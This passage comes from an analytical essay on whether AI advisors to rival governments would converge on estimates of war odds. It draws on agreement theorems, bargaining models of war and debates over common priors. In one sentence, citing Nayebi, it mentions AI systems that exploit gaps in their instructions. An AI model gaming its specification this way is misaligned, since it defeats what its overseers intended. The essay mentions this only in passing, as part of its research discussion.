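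For two advisors, this would replace the first two premises of the convergence argument with a condition that ordinary computers can meet. But the condition applies to a long series of predictions with known outcomes. A particular war happens at most once, and if the advisors' agreement prevents it, nobody finds out whether their forecast was right.

The advisors could build a record on other questions, such as missile tests, border clashes and wars between other countries. The theorem would still apply, because it doesn't assume that one day's question resembles the next. For the same reason, it guarantees little about any single question. If the advisors had discussed 10,000 questions with a 5% failure rate, they could have failed to agree on 500 of them, and a war between two superpowers might easily be one of the failures. Such a war would differ from nearly everything else in the record,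 so success on thousands of missile tests would not guarantee agreement about it.

Collina and colleagues also have a version for a single conversation, but it brings back the strong assumptions. Both parties must be perfect Bayesian reasoners with the same prior, and that prior must match how the world generates cases. They then agree within 3/(ε²δ) messages, or 6,000 in the 10-point case. So calibration shows that finite reasoners can agree on most of a long list of questions, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree on the one question that decides between peace and war.

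### The cost of not sharing a prior

Aaronson's limit on messages requires a common prior. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how long agents take to agree without one. The paper is about aligning AI with human preferences, but its mathematics applies to agreement in general. Two agents considering a single question need at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states.

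The second part is only about 40,000 for a 10-point gap and a 5% failure rate, but D doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact. With 100 such facts, D is about 10^30, and two advisors exchanging a billion messages a second would take about 40 trillion years to send D messages. In Aaronson's setting, the same 100 facts would not raise the limit.

Nayebi's formula gives a number of messages sufficient for agreement, so a particular pair of advisors might need far fewer. If their priors differed only on a few broad questions, such as how reliable new weapons are, they would hardly need to go through every state one by one. Nayebi also proves in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026) that some communication overhead is unavoidable once there are enough agents or objectives, however rational or powerful the agents are. Two advisors discussing one war have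 the fewest possible of both, so the number of states is a bigger obstacle for them.

The 2026 paper also warns that when the number of states is very large, agents that learn from a limited sample will systematically miss rare states with severe losses. Nayebi is concerned with AI systems that exploit gaps in their instructions, but advisors that forecast war by sampling could have a similar problem. If both advisors missed the same rare path to disaster, they could agree on a wrong forecast.

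### When the disagreement is about the calculation

Advisors with limited time and computing power might also disagree partly because they hold different secrets and partly because they make different mistakes. The economist Robin Hanson argues in his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, that secrets cannot be an essential part of the explanation. His agents are "Bayesian wannabes", who want to reason perfectly but know that they make errors.

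In Hanson's simplest example, two people estimate the value of a gold coin. They agree on its radius, its thickness and the price of gold, but they use different approximations of π, so their estimates differ. Because they disagree only about a calculation, neither could change the other's mind by revealing a fact about the coin.

Hanson's theorem connects every lasting disagreement to one of this kind. Suppose A's advisor puts the chance of success at 60%, B's puts it at 40%, and both know both estimates.

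1. With a common prior, perfect reasoners in the advisors' positions would have the same average estimate across all the states in which this disagreement is common knowledge. This is the averaging step in Aumann's proof.
2. The real advisors' averages are 20 points apart, so their average errors must also differ by 20 points.
3. A's advisor believes that its own average error is about zero, since it would have corrected any error it could detect. It concludes that B's estimates are about 20 points too low on average.
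4. B's advisor believes that its own average error is about zero. So the two also disagree about B's average error.

An average error covers all the states in question, so it's the same whichever of them is true. In principle, someone with no secret information could calculate it. The advisors' disagreement about the war therefore implies a second disagreement, about an average error, that no intelligence report could settle.

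The argument requires the advisors to share a prior and nearly agree that they disagree, including about which of them has the higher estimate. Each must consider itself roughly unbiased, and at least one must keep its beliefs about the errors consistent with the arithmetic above. They must also nearly agree that these conditions hold. In the published version, *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Hanson describes the disagreement about average error as similar in size to the original disagreement.

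Secrets may still do harm, because rivals may never communicate honestly enough to meet Hanson's conditions. Hanson also didn't show that the advisors would settle their second disagreement. An average error over a vast number of states would be extremely hard to calculate, and Aaronson points out that the theorem provides no procedure for reaching agreement.

If two honest advisors with a common prior still disagreed after a long exchange, they could look for the cause by comparing their methods on invented wars that involved no real forces. If A's advisor consistently gave attackers better odds than B's did, the two could work through one of these wars in more detail to find out whose shortcut was responsible. Neither government would have to reveal a war plan, but the advisors might have to reveal something about how they reason, which their governments might also want to keep secret.

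### How large a gap would remain

Some errors from limited computing power shrink quickly as the advisors do more computing. Suppose both advisors had the same evidence and the same detailed model of the war, and each estimated the odds by running random simulations. About 900 runs each would put their estimates within 10 points of each other with at least 95% probability, by a standard bound that Aaronson also uses. About 22,000 runs each would bring them within 2 points. A superintelligence could presumably run that many unless each simulation needed an enormous amount of computing power.

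Running a simulation more times would not remove an error in its model of the war. One advisor might save time by treating each brigade as a single unit, while the other simulated every vehicle but only for the first week. Both shortcuts could be sensible and still give different odds, even after a million runs. Equally capable advisors could choose different shortcuts, and their errors might not cancel out, but both could probably recognize a better calculation when they saw one.

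If two superhuman advisors shared a common prior, had months to prepare and were willing to compare methods, limited computation alone would probably not keep their estimates far apart. Nobody has proved this, and the only general procedure guaranteed to bring them to agreement takes far too much computation to be practical. But it takes that much because it assumes so little about the reasoners, and Aaronson himself concluded that different priors were a more fundamental source of disagreement than complexity. Limited computation is a greater risk in a crisis that leaves the advisors only minutes to calculate, especially if the attacker would lose so little in a surprise attack that a gap of a few percentage points between two hurried estimates could rule out a deal.

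## Whether war from private information requires disagreement about the odds

The fifth step of the convergence argument is that private information is dangerous because it makes the two sides disagree about who would win. If this step is wrong, then even if two advisors agreed about the odds, their governments could still fight because of something one side didn't know about the other.

Game theorists have challenged this step in two ways. Some models suggest that rational rivals would never fight just because their estimates of the odds differed, so better estimates would not prevent any wars between them. In other models, rational rivals go to war even when their estimates are close or identical.

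### A bet that nobody should take

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate the case against mutual optimism with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own roll. If both agree to play, the player with the higher roll wins 1 unit from the other, and a tie pays nothing. Each player also pays a fee of less than 1/6 of a unit to play, which represents the cost of war. If either declines, no money changes hands.

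If Alice thinks only about her own roll, she will agree to play with a 4, 5 or 6. A 4 beats three of Bob's six possible rolls and loses to two, so she expects to gain 1/6, which more than covers the fee. With a 3 she expects to lose. The same is true for Bob. If both roll a 6, each sees a five-in-six chance of winning outright, which is an extreme case of mutual optimism.

But Alice's decision matters only if Bob also agrees to play, and Bob won't play if he rolled below 4. So Alice can't win with a 4 and should decline, and so should Bob. Once neither will play with a 4, a 5 can at best tie, so they should decline with a 5 too. If they play only with 6s, they always tie and pay the fee for nothing. So neither of them plays, whatever they rolled.

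In the military version, each government has a private report on the quality of its own troops. A government with an excellent report might expect to win. But if it sees that its rival is also ready to fight, it should conclude that the rival's report is excellent too, and lower its estimate of its chances.

Fey and Ramsay prove that war never occurs in any equilibrium of a large class of such games. (In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.) They assume that the two sides share a prior and reason perfectly, that war always destroys something of value, and that it is common knowledge when a war is about to start. They also assume that either side can choose a settlement instead, so war requires both sides' consent. The settlement's terms may depend on the facts, but not on which side chose it.

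The proof uses the same averaging step as Aumann's. Suppose war costs each side 10% of the prize. In every state of the world in which they fight, each side must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement. Because the start of a war is common knowledge, these states form a self-evident set, and each side's average over the whole set must also be at least as high under war. But the two sides' averages add up to 100% of the prize under the settlement and only 80% under war, so they can't both do at least as well by fighting.

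Fey and Ramsay build on similar results about markets, the "no-trade theorems" that Paul Milgrom, Nancy Stokey and other economists published in the 1980s. These theorems show that two people can't have common knowledge that both expect to gain from trading a risky asset. If a well-informed seller is eager to sell a share at $50, the buyer should wonder whether the seller knows it is worth less. Fey and Ramsay extend the idea to cases where the value of not betting is also uncertain, since governments may not know exactly what a settlement would give them.

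If this result applied to real crises, the advisors wouldn't have to agree on anything for war to be avoided. Two players who have both rolled a 6 decline the bet even though each still rates their own roll highly. Only the decision to fight has to be common knowledge, not the estimates behind it. An advisor could prevent a war by explaining to its own leaders what the rival's readiness to fight implies.

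### Imperfect reasoners and different priors

The theorem also holds under some kinds of bad reasoning. Fey and Ramsay replace perfect reasoning with the weaker requirements that neither side ever rules out the true state of the world and that each side's possible sets of beliefs are nested. Nested means that, for any two situations, either the lists of states a side considers possible have nothing in common or one list contains the other.

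For example, suppose a leader's spies always report when an enemy fleet leaves port. If no report arrives, a perfect reasoner concludes that the fleet is still there, but an inattentive leader still thinks it might have left. With a report, the inattentive leader considers only one possibility, that the fleet has left. Without a report, the leader considers both possibilities. The first set of possibilities is contained in the second, so the beliefs are nested. Fey and Ramsay argue that leaders who ignore unpleasant news also have nested beliefs.

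War becomes possible if either condition fails. A side that is certain to lose may fight if it has ruled out the true state in favour of one where it wins. The need for nesting is less obvious, but an example adapted from Fey and Ramsay's appendix illustrates it. Three states have probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and A wins only in state 2. B can't tell the states apart, so it gives itself a 4/7 (57%) chance of winning. A recognizes state 2 when it occurs, but in state 1 it thinks the state is 1 or 2, and in state 3 it thinks the state is 2 or 3. In both of those cases, A gives itself a 60% chance.

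If the settlement is an even split and war costs each side 5%, A expects at least 55% from war and B expects 52%, so they fight in all three states. In state 1, a perfect reasoner would rule out state 2 because it would have recognized it. A misses this inference, so the possibility of state 2 makes A more optimistic in two separate situations.

A superintelligent advisor seems unlikely to make that mistake. It might more easily rule out the true state without realizing it, for instance if the rival had a weapon the advisor had never imagined.

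Different priors can also lead to war. In the earlier case, A puts its own chance of winning at 70%, B puts A's chance at 40%, and no division satisfies both. Suppose the gap comes entirely from their priors. A already knew what B believed and thinks B is mistaken, so it learns nothing from B's willingness to fight, and both choose to fight.

Fey and Ramsay show that any finite game between imperfect reasoners who share a prior is strategically equivalent to a game between perfect reasoners with different priors, and vice versa. So the theorem still holds with some differences between priors, just as it does with some mistakes in reasoning. They cite earlier work in economics for the exact limits.

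### Why a country cannot simply choose peace

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that either side can choose a settlement instead of war. Fey and Ramsay chose this assumption to make mutual optimism the only possible cause of war, so that they could test whether it could cause one. They don't present it as a realistic description of crises. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the assumption prevents war by itself, whatever the two sides believe.

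In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, both sides know that each has a 50% chance of winning and that war would cost each of them 25% of the prize, so war is worth 25% to each. The settlement gives A 80% and B 20%, so B would rather fight. But in the model, A can choose the settlement, and B then has to accept its 20%. Neither side is uncertain about anything, so this peace has nothing to do with information. It depends on A being able to refuse a war as an investor can refuse a trade, which a country facing an invasion can't do.

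Fey and Ramsay also put their result in terms of a hotline. If both sides know war is coming and can still talk, at least one will want to call with a proposal the other will accept. Slantchev and Tarar built a model of this. A makes an offer, and if B rejects it, A can either let the war begin or make another offer. If A likes the status quo, it keeps making offers and never has to concede anything, so B is left with the status quo forever, even if it could gain much more by fighting. Slantchev and Tarar call this result "substantively silly" and insist that a settlement must give each side at least as much as it expects from war.

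War can also occur if the terms of a settlement depend on who gives way. Fey and Ramsay give an example in which each side has a 50% chance of winning and both know it. If both negotiate, they split the prize evenly, but if only one stands firm, it gets everything. If both stand firm, they fight, and war is worth 40% of the prize to each side after costs of 10% each. Standing firm is better whatever the other side does, because it yields 100% instead of 50% if the other negotiates and 40% instead of nothing if the other stands firm. They therefore fight, and two advisors who agreed about the odds could not dissuade them on those grounds, since both sides already know the odds.

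### Gambling on a weak rival

In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, B has a small share of the prize and will fight unless A gives it more. A makes a single offer, which B can accept or reject by going to war. Suppose B has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and 40% if it is weak, and war costs each side 10% of the prize's value. B knows whether it is strong or weak, but A does not. Game theorists call these two possible versions of B types.

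A strong B will accept any offer of at least 60% of the prize, and a weak B any offer of at least 30%. So A can offer 60%, which either type accepts, or 30%, which only a weak B accepts. If A offers 60% and B is weak, A gives away 30 points more than necessary. If A offers 30% and B is strong, they fight, and A ends up 20 points worse off than if it had offered 60%. The lower offer is the better gamble if A thinks the chance that B is strong is below 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

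| Total cost of war | Chance that B is strong | A's expected share from the low offer | A's share from the generous offer | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 70% | 35% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 45% | 60% | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 72% | 60% | 20% |

In the first row, war follows half the time, although both sides are rational and share a prior. If the total cost rises to 60%, the threshold falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. If A sees a 50% chance that B is strong, it then makes the generous offer, and there is no war. But even at this higher cost, A would still risk war if it thought B was probably weak, as in the last row.

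In the first row, A puts B's chance of winning at 55%, averaging over the two types, and a strong B puts it at 70%. This 15-point gap is smaller than the 20% total cost of war, so by their own estimates both sides would do better with any division that gave B between 60% and 65% than by fighting. A doesn't offer one because it hopes to give a weak B much less, so A and a strong B fight.

A strong B wants to prove its strength to get a better offer, whereas a trader with good private information wants to hide it. But, as in Fearon's model, B can't prove its strength just by talking. Slantchev and Tarar argue that A can learn from B's threats only if they carry a real risk of war, because otherwise a weak B would make them too. Mobilizing an army might persuade A, but it might also start the war.

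In the two-type model, A learns from B's rejection that B is strong. Both sides now put B's chance of winning at 70%, and A would raise its offer to 60%, but the rejection has already started the war. Fey and Ramsay therefore deny that mutual optimism causes this war, since only the rules of the game keep A from making a better offer. This argument doesn't help the convergence argument much, because the two sides agree about the odds when the fighting begins.

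A second offer might not prevent war either. Slantchev and Tarar consider a case where B is one of three types, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning. Suppose A thinks the three types are equally likely, and each side again loses 10% by fighting.

| A's offer to B | Types that accept | A's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% type only | 46.7% |
| 40% | 25% and 50% types | 45% |
| 65% | all three | 35% |

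A offers 15%. If B rejects this and A could make one last offer, it would choose 40%, because it would still think there was an even chance that B was the 50% type. A would then have to fight if B was the 75% type. If B expected a better offer after every rejection, even the weakest type would reject the first offer, so A would no longer learn anything from a rejection.

In the same example, the two sides can go to war even when their estimates match. Averaging over B's possible types, A puts B's chance of winning at 50%. If B is the middle type, it also puts its own chance at 50%. But A offers 15% and B will accept no less than 40%, so in the one-offer game they go to war. A doesn't know that B's own estimate is 50%. If it did, it would offer 40% and B would accept.

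### Optimism without war, and war without optimism

Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, object that Slantchev and Tarar's results come partly from their definitions. Slantchev and Tarar count A as optimistic when it puts the chance of a strong rival below the threshold, which is exactly when it makes the risky offer. War then requires optimism on both sides almost by definition. Below the threshold, greater optimism even makes war less likely. If A puts the chance of a strong rival at 10% instead of 50%, the chance of war also falls from 50% to 10%.

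The results also change if A has any private information of its own. A strong A then has a reason to demand more to show its strength. Slightly weaker versions of A have a reason to copy it, so B sometimes refuses. Fey and Ramsay prove that some risk of war always remains in this bargaining game, unless war would be so terrible that even the strongest B would rather give up the whole prize. The proof makes the standard assumption that B attributes unexpected demands to the version of A with the most to gain.

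This holds even if A is almost certain to lose. Suppose A's chance of winning is below 1% whatever secrets the two sides hold, though those secrets still affect it slightly. The two sides' estimates of A's chance must then be within 1 percentage point of each other, but the risk of war is not zero. The theorem doesn't determine how large that risk is, but it is presumably small, because A can't gain much from a bolder demand.

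Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) also drops the assumption that either side can impose peace, and their *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) develops the results further. In both papers, either side can start a war on its own, and a side is called optimistic if it expects more from war than from peace based only on its own information.

The first example involves a new weapon such as poison gas. Each side is equally likely to have gas, gas masks or neither, and knows only its own equipment. The table gives A's chance of winning.

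| | B has gas | B has masks | B has neither | A's average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has gas | 50% | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| A has masks | 70% | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| A has neither | 10% | 50% | 50% | 37% |

Suppose peace gives each side half the prize and war costs each side 5%. A side with gas or masks then expects about 52% from war, so it is optimistic, but in the only equilibrium it attacks only if it has gas.

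A side with masks doesn't attack, because its choice matters only when the rival isn't attacking. A rival that isn't attacking has no gas, so the masks are useless and war would be worth only 50% − 5% = 45%. For a side with gas, the same inference makes war look better, because it wins 60% of the time on average against a rival with either masks or nothing.

If both sides have masks, both are optimistic but there is no war. If one side has gas and the other has neither gas nor masks, they fight even though only one of them is optimistic. Their estimates of their own chances, 57% and 37%, add up to less than 100%.

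In the second example, neither side is ever optimistic. Each side has a one-third chance of having a serious weakness. A sound side beats a weak one 65% of the time, and otherwise the odds are even. Each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A sound side gives itself a 55% chance of winning, so it expects 45% of the prize from war and would prefer its half. In one equilibrium, nobody attacks.

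But in another equilibrium, every sound side attacks. If A expects this, its own choice matters only when B holds back, which B does only when it is weak. Against a weak B, war is worth 65% − 10% = 55%, so a sound A attacks too. The probability of war is then 8/9. Advisors might well help the two governments settle on the peaceful equilibrium, but they would have to change what each government expected the other to do, because more accurate odds would not be enough.

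These two examples fix the peace terms at an even split, so they suit a dispute over a rigid status quo better than one in which the sides can bargain. For that setting, Fey and Ramsay prove that in any equilibrium where neither side chooses at random, there is some risk of war if one side is optimistic in even one possible state of the world. They also prove that if war ever occurs in such an equilibrium, it sometimes occurs without mutual optimism. They compare war to the light in an office that two students share. Both students may be inside when the light is on, but one is enough to turn it on.

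### When both sides know the facts but not each other's knowledge

Two sides can also know all the relevant facts without having common knowledge of them. Chadefaux argues in *What the Enemy Knows* that this lack of common knowledge can make war rational.

The two-type example can show how. B again wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 40% if it is weak, and each side's losses from fighting equal 10% of the prize. This time B makes a single demand, and they fight if A refuses. A strong B demands 60%. A weak B could safely ask for just under 50%, because A would expect only 60% − 10% = 50% from war even if it knew that B was weak.

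A weak B could also bluff by demanding 60%. If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, A gives in, because giving in leaves it with 40% and war would be worth only 35%. If A knows that B is weak, A refuses and they fight, which leaves B with 30% on average. If B thinks there is an 80% chance that A doesn't know, the bluff is worth 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% to B, which is more than it could get safely.

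Now suppose that A has a spy and knows that B is weak. B bluffs, A refuses, and they go to war, even though both put B's chance of winning at exactly 40%. If B had known about the spy, it would have asked for just under 50% and received it.

More bargaining doesn't necessarily close this gap. In a supplement to the paper, Chadefaux adds a second round of negotiation and allows infinitely many types of B. That game has no peaceful equilibrium of the kind theorists usually look for.

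### What the advisors would need to know about each other

The fifth step of the convergence argument is therefore wrong as it stands. Private information can cause a war between rational sides whose estimates of the odds match, because one side doesn't know the least the other will accept or what the other has found out. The advisors would need common knowledge of each side's type to remove this cause of war. An estimate averaged over all the rival's possible types is not enough, even if it happens to equal the rival's own.

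The advisors wouldn't have to share every secret. When A didn't know whether B's reserves were in the north or the south, B's chance of winning was 50% either way, so where they were didn't affect the least B would accept. A's advisor needs to know only the facts that change this minimum, which also depends on the losses B is willing to bear. In the bargaining examples where B could be stronger or weaker, B's own estimate of its chances would be enough. If B's advisor said 70% or 40%, and A knew the answer was honest, A would know which offer to make.

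However, a single exchange of estimates might not reveal each side's type. In the poison gas example, a side with gas and a side with masks both first estimate their chance of winning at 57%. If both sides announce 57%, each learns that the other has either gas or masks. A side with gas then lowers its estimate to 40%, and a side with masks raises its estimate to 60%, so a second announcement reveals which of the two a side has.

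The third step, which makes the estimates common knowledge, therefore has to give each side a reliable view of the other advisor's true estimate. In the two-type example where A makes the offer, a weak B would get 60% of the prize instead of 30% if A believed that B's advisor had said 70%, so B's government has a strong reason to hide the true figure of 40%.

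## Whether equally capable advisors would start from the same priors

The second step of the convergence argument is that the two advisors have a common prior, without which Aumann's proof fails.

Suppose A is considering a new kind of attack, such as a drone swarm aimed at B's command posts. A wins the war if the attack works and loses if it fails. A's advisor gives the attack an 80% chance of working, and B's advisor gives it a 20% chance.

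Evidence alone could produce this gap. Perhaps both advisors began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then each side secretly ran eight tests. A's tests had seven successes and one failure, and B's had the reverse. The correct estimates are then (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 80% and (1 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 20%. If each advisor knows that the other saw eight tests, it can work out the other's results from the other's estimate, and both move to 50%. Aumann gives a smaller example, in which two people each toss the same coin of unknown bias once. One sees heads and estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, the other sees tails and estimates 1/3, and both say 1/2 after exchanging estimates.

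But perhaps neither side ran any tests, and the advisors started with priors of 80% and 20%. Each advisor would then learn nothing about drones from the other's number, so neither would have an obvious reason to change its own.

### The case for a common prior

Harsanyi held that only a difference in information can rationally lead two people to assign different probabilities, a view game theorists call the Harsanyi doctrine. Philosophers defend a similar claim, the Uniqueness Thesis. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, says roughly that if one attitude to a claim is fully rational given some evidence, anyone with the same evidence and a different attitude is less than fully rational. If this is true, any two advisors capable enough to find the rational prior will share it.

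Under the doctrine, anyone who thinks that priors differ also has to explain why. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, ask where different priors could come from if not from education, culture or experience, which the doctrine counts as information. They complain that explaining war by different priors is like saying that nations fight because they enjoy it.

An AI advisor's training data is also information in this sense. If one advisor had learned mostly from American military writing and the other from Chinese, they could in principle exchange that material. They could still differ in their design, the random numbers that set their starting points, the order in which they saw their data, and what their developers chose to reward. None of these factors is evidence about drones, so any difference they cause between the advisors is a true difference in priors, and it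 looks arbitrary.

Aumann acknowledged that his own theorem might count against the doctrine, because people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily about subjective probabilities". He did not think this settled the matter, since such people may suspect each other of systematic mistakes.

### The case against

The usual theory of rational choice, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, does not require people to have the same prior. It requires each person's preferences to be consistent, and derives both probabilities and values from them. An advisor that gave the attack an 80% chance of working and a 30% chance of failing would be inconsistent. But one advisor could give it an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of failing, another could give the reverse, and both would be consistent. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why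 economists let people differ in their values but not in their prior probabilities, when Savage's theory treats the two alike.

Morris also considers an argument from everyday experience, which Lederman quotes. With common priors, rational people could not publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman replies that Aumann's theorem also requires the two people to have common knowledge that they share a prior. Jurors who disagree after a long trial might have the same prior without knowing that they do.

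This reply supports common priors, but it makes the convergence argument harder to complete. Suppose the advisors share a prior, but B's advisor suspects that A's developers trained A's advisor to be optimistic. When A's advisor announces 80%, B's advisor will attribute part of that figure to optimism and revise its own estimate too little. To remove the suspicion, A might have to let B examine how A's advisor works, and few governments would allow that.

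Another objection is that the prior may not exist. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, distinguishes two ways to read models like Aumann's. On one reading, the states of the world only record what people believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. There was never an earlier stage at which they held a prior, so it is meaningless to ask whether they held the same one. On the other reading, that stage was real, but Gul considers this view "distinctively non-Bayesian".

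Aumann restated the doctrine in a reply published the same year, which Fey and Ramsay take to show that a common prior is the appropriate assumption if rational people's world views differ because of their experiences. This argument works only if experience explains the whole difference. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) answer the complaint about meaning more directly, by restating versions of the assumption entirely in terms of people's present beliefs, with no imaginary earlier stage.

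Gul's objection is also less of a problem for software. A government could save a copy of its advisor before showing the advisor any secret intelligence, then ask the copy for its estimate. That estimate would be the advisor's prior with respect to that intelligence. It is harder to know whether the saved copies of two rival advisors would give different estimates only because of their training data.

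### Where the priors came from

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) asks what an agent can rationally believe about the origin of its own prior. In its example, someone who learned that their firm belief in singing fleas came from an experiment on their brain would presumably give it up.

Standard models can't represent this question, because in them every agent's prior is the same in every state of the world. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which the agent doesn't yet know which priors it and the others will get. He calls its beliefs at this stage its pre-prior. His pre-rationality condition requires the agent's prior to be what its pre-prior would become on learning who got which prior. In symbols,

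q(E | p_A, p_B) = p_A(E),

where q is the pre-prior of A's advisor, p_A and p_B are the two advisors' priors, and E is an event, here the attack working.

Suppose the two advisors came from separate training runs, and only the random starting numbers, called seeds, led A's advisor to start by giving A's attack an 80% chance of working and B's advisor to start at 20%. The condition requires the pre-prior of A's advisor to give the attack an 80% chance with the actual seeds and a 20% chance if the seeds had been swapped. But swapping the seeds wouldn't affect whether drones can get past B's defences, so the pre-prior should give the same probability in both cases, which contradicts the condition. Hanson proves that if an agent considers an event equally likely whether or not two priors are exchanged, those priors must agree about the event.

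To keep its 80% estimate, A's advisor would have to believe that its own training tracked the truth about drones, and that B's did so only to the extent that it followed A's. B's advisor would have to believe the reverse. Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. They can't both justify their views by appealing to their genes, because the rules of inheritance are the same for both and have no connection with the size of the universe.

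The argument is strongest when the training runs differed only in their random seeds. If the runs used different methods, A's advisor might have a good reason to trust its own prior more, perhaps because A's developers had tested their method on a century of battles. Hanson does not assume that the pre-priors match, so two advisors could consistently hold opposite views about whose training was better. They could test those views by comparing their records on other questions. If the records were equally good, neither would have much reason to favour its own prior.

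Not everyone accepts that rationality requires any of this. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay about Hanson's argument, discusses an example by the writer Wei Dai. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third. The robot can learn how its prior was chosen and still keep it without breaking any law of probability. The essay argues that something is wrong with the robot's position but also, like Wei Dai, that Hanson doesn't explain what the robot should believe instead. Hanson thinks a complete method of becoming rational from any starting point is too much to ask for.

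Developers can repeat an AI's training run with many different seeds and average the results, which people cannot do for themselves. If an advisor's estimate was 80% but most runs gave about 55%, the comparison would show roughly how far to adjust the estimate. The two sides' averages should be close if they used similar methods and data, but if they built very different systems, there would be no single group of runs to average over. Hanson sees a similar limit for people, since he allows that a rational prior might depend on attitudes shared by the whole species.

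### Whether evidence would remove the difference

Two advisors with different priors might still come to agree as they see more of the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in 1962, and *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes it as one basis for the hope that shared evidence resolves disagreement. The theorem applies when both reasoners see the same endless stream of observations, update by conditional probability, and never give zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Each should then be certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will become and remain arbitrarily close.

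The theorem doesn't limit how long this will take. Suppose each advisor represents its uncertainty about the drone attack's true success rate with a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates. A's advisor has the prior Beta(8,2), so it forecasts as if the real record had 8 extra successes and 2 extra failures. B's advisor has the prior Beta(2,8), which adds 2 successes and 8 failures. Both then watch the same trials, half of which succeed.

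| Trials | Successes | A's advisor | B's advisor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 10 | 5 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 100 | 50 | 52.7% | 47.3% | 5.5 points |
| 290 | 145 | 51% | 49% | 2 points |

After n trials, the gap between the advisors' estimates is 6/(10 + n), whatever the results. If the total cost of war is 20% of the prize, 20 trials narrow the gap enough for a deal, but if it is 2%, the advisors need 290. The number of trials needed also depends on how firmly they hold their priors. If they began with Beta(80,20) and Beta(20,80), their first estimates would still be 80% and 20%, but they would need 200 trials to narrow the gap to 20 points.

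The advisors may have almost no trials to learn from when a war involves new weapons. Nobody has seen two great powers use large drone swarms against each other's command posts, and an attack that depends on surprise may work only once before the other side adapts. Firing-range tests provide some evidence, but the advisors may disagree about how much they can infer from it about a real war.

### When more evidence doesn't help

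Advisors can continue to disagree about what the evidence means no matter how much of it they see. Suppose both advisors receive many reports on drone tests from the same source. If the source is honest, 70% of the reports will be favourable if the attack works, and 30% will be if it doesn't. If the source is deceiving them, these figures are reversed. Both advisors are 95% sure that the source is honest.

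After thousands of reports, 70% are favourable. Either the attack works and the source is honest, or it doesn't and the source is deceptive. The reports multiply the odds of the first explanation over the second by 95/5 = 19. A's advisor started at odds of 4:1 and is now at 76:1, or about 99%. B's advisor started at 1:4 and is now at 4.75:1, or about 83%. The gap has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 16, but further reports from this source will never close it. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins still holds, because both advisors make the same forecast of the next report even though they disagree about how likely it is that the attack works.

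The same report can push two advisors apart if they disagree enough about whether to trust its source. Suppose both advisors begin with a 50% estimate that an attack succeeded, and a source that either always tells the truth or always lies reports that it failed. If A's advisor is 80% sure that the source lies and B's is 80% sure that it tells the truth, A's advisor moves to 80% and B's to 20%. Freeborn and colleagues describe earlier work by Freeborn showing that fully rational agents can polarize in this general way when their views on a question are tied to other beliefs, such as how far to trust a source.

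The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2016 that a substantial disagreement can last forever even if each reasoner has almost no doubt about how to read the signals.

Suppose A's advisor is almost sure that 70% of the reports will be favourable if the attack works and 30% if it doesn't. B's advisor is almost sure that the figures are 60% and 40%. In the long run, 70% of the reports are favourable. A's advisor expected this rate if the attack works, so it becomes nearly certain that the attack works. B's advisor considered this rate very unlikely either way, since it is 10 points from one of its predictions and 30 points from the other. Its conclusion depends on how quickly the probability it gives to a rate falls as that rate gets further from a prediction.

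If B's advisor assigns prediction errors probabilities that fall with the square of their size, the observed rate favours a working attack by (30/10)² = 9 to 1. B's advisor moves from odds of 1:4 to 9:4, or about 69%, while A's is near 100%. Making B's advisor more confident in its predictions leaves the ratio at 9 to 1, because both large errors become less likely in the same proportion. If its probabilities instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the evidence favours a working attack by almost 9 million to 1, and the two advisors agree.

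The size of the lasting gap also depends on how differently the advisors read the signals. If B's advisor had predicted 69% and 31%, it would have ended up within 1 point of A's, even with the slowly falling probabilities. Capable advisors that had studied the same sources for years might well be this close, but they might not be for a source they had never used before.

### A universal starting point

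The advisors might avoid arbitrary priors by adopting a universal one. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours simple explanations. The prior probability of a series of observations is the chance that a general-purpose computer, given random bits as its program, would produce output beginning with that series. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program at random, so explanations that need shorter programs get more weight. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but an advisor might approximate it.

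The length of a program depends on the language of the computer that runs it, which theorists call the reference machine. If the theory that the drone attack works takes 2 bits fewer to write on A's machine than the theory that it fails, A's odds that it works are 4:1, a probability of 80%. If it takes 2 bits more on B's machine, B's odds are 1:4, a probability of 20%. This 4-bit difference between the machines accounts for the whole disagreement.

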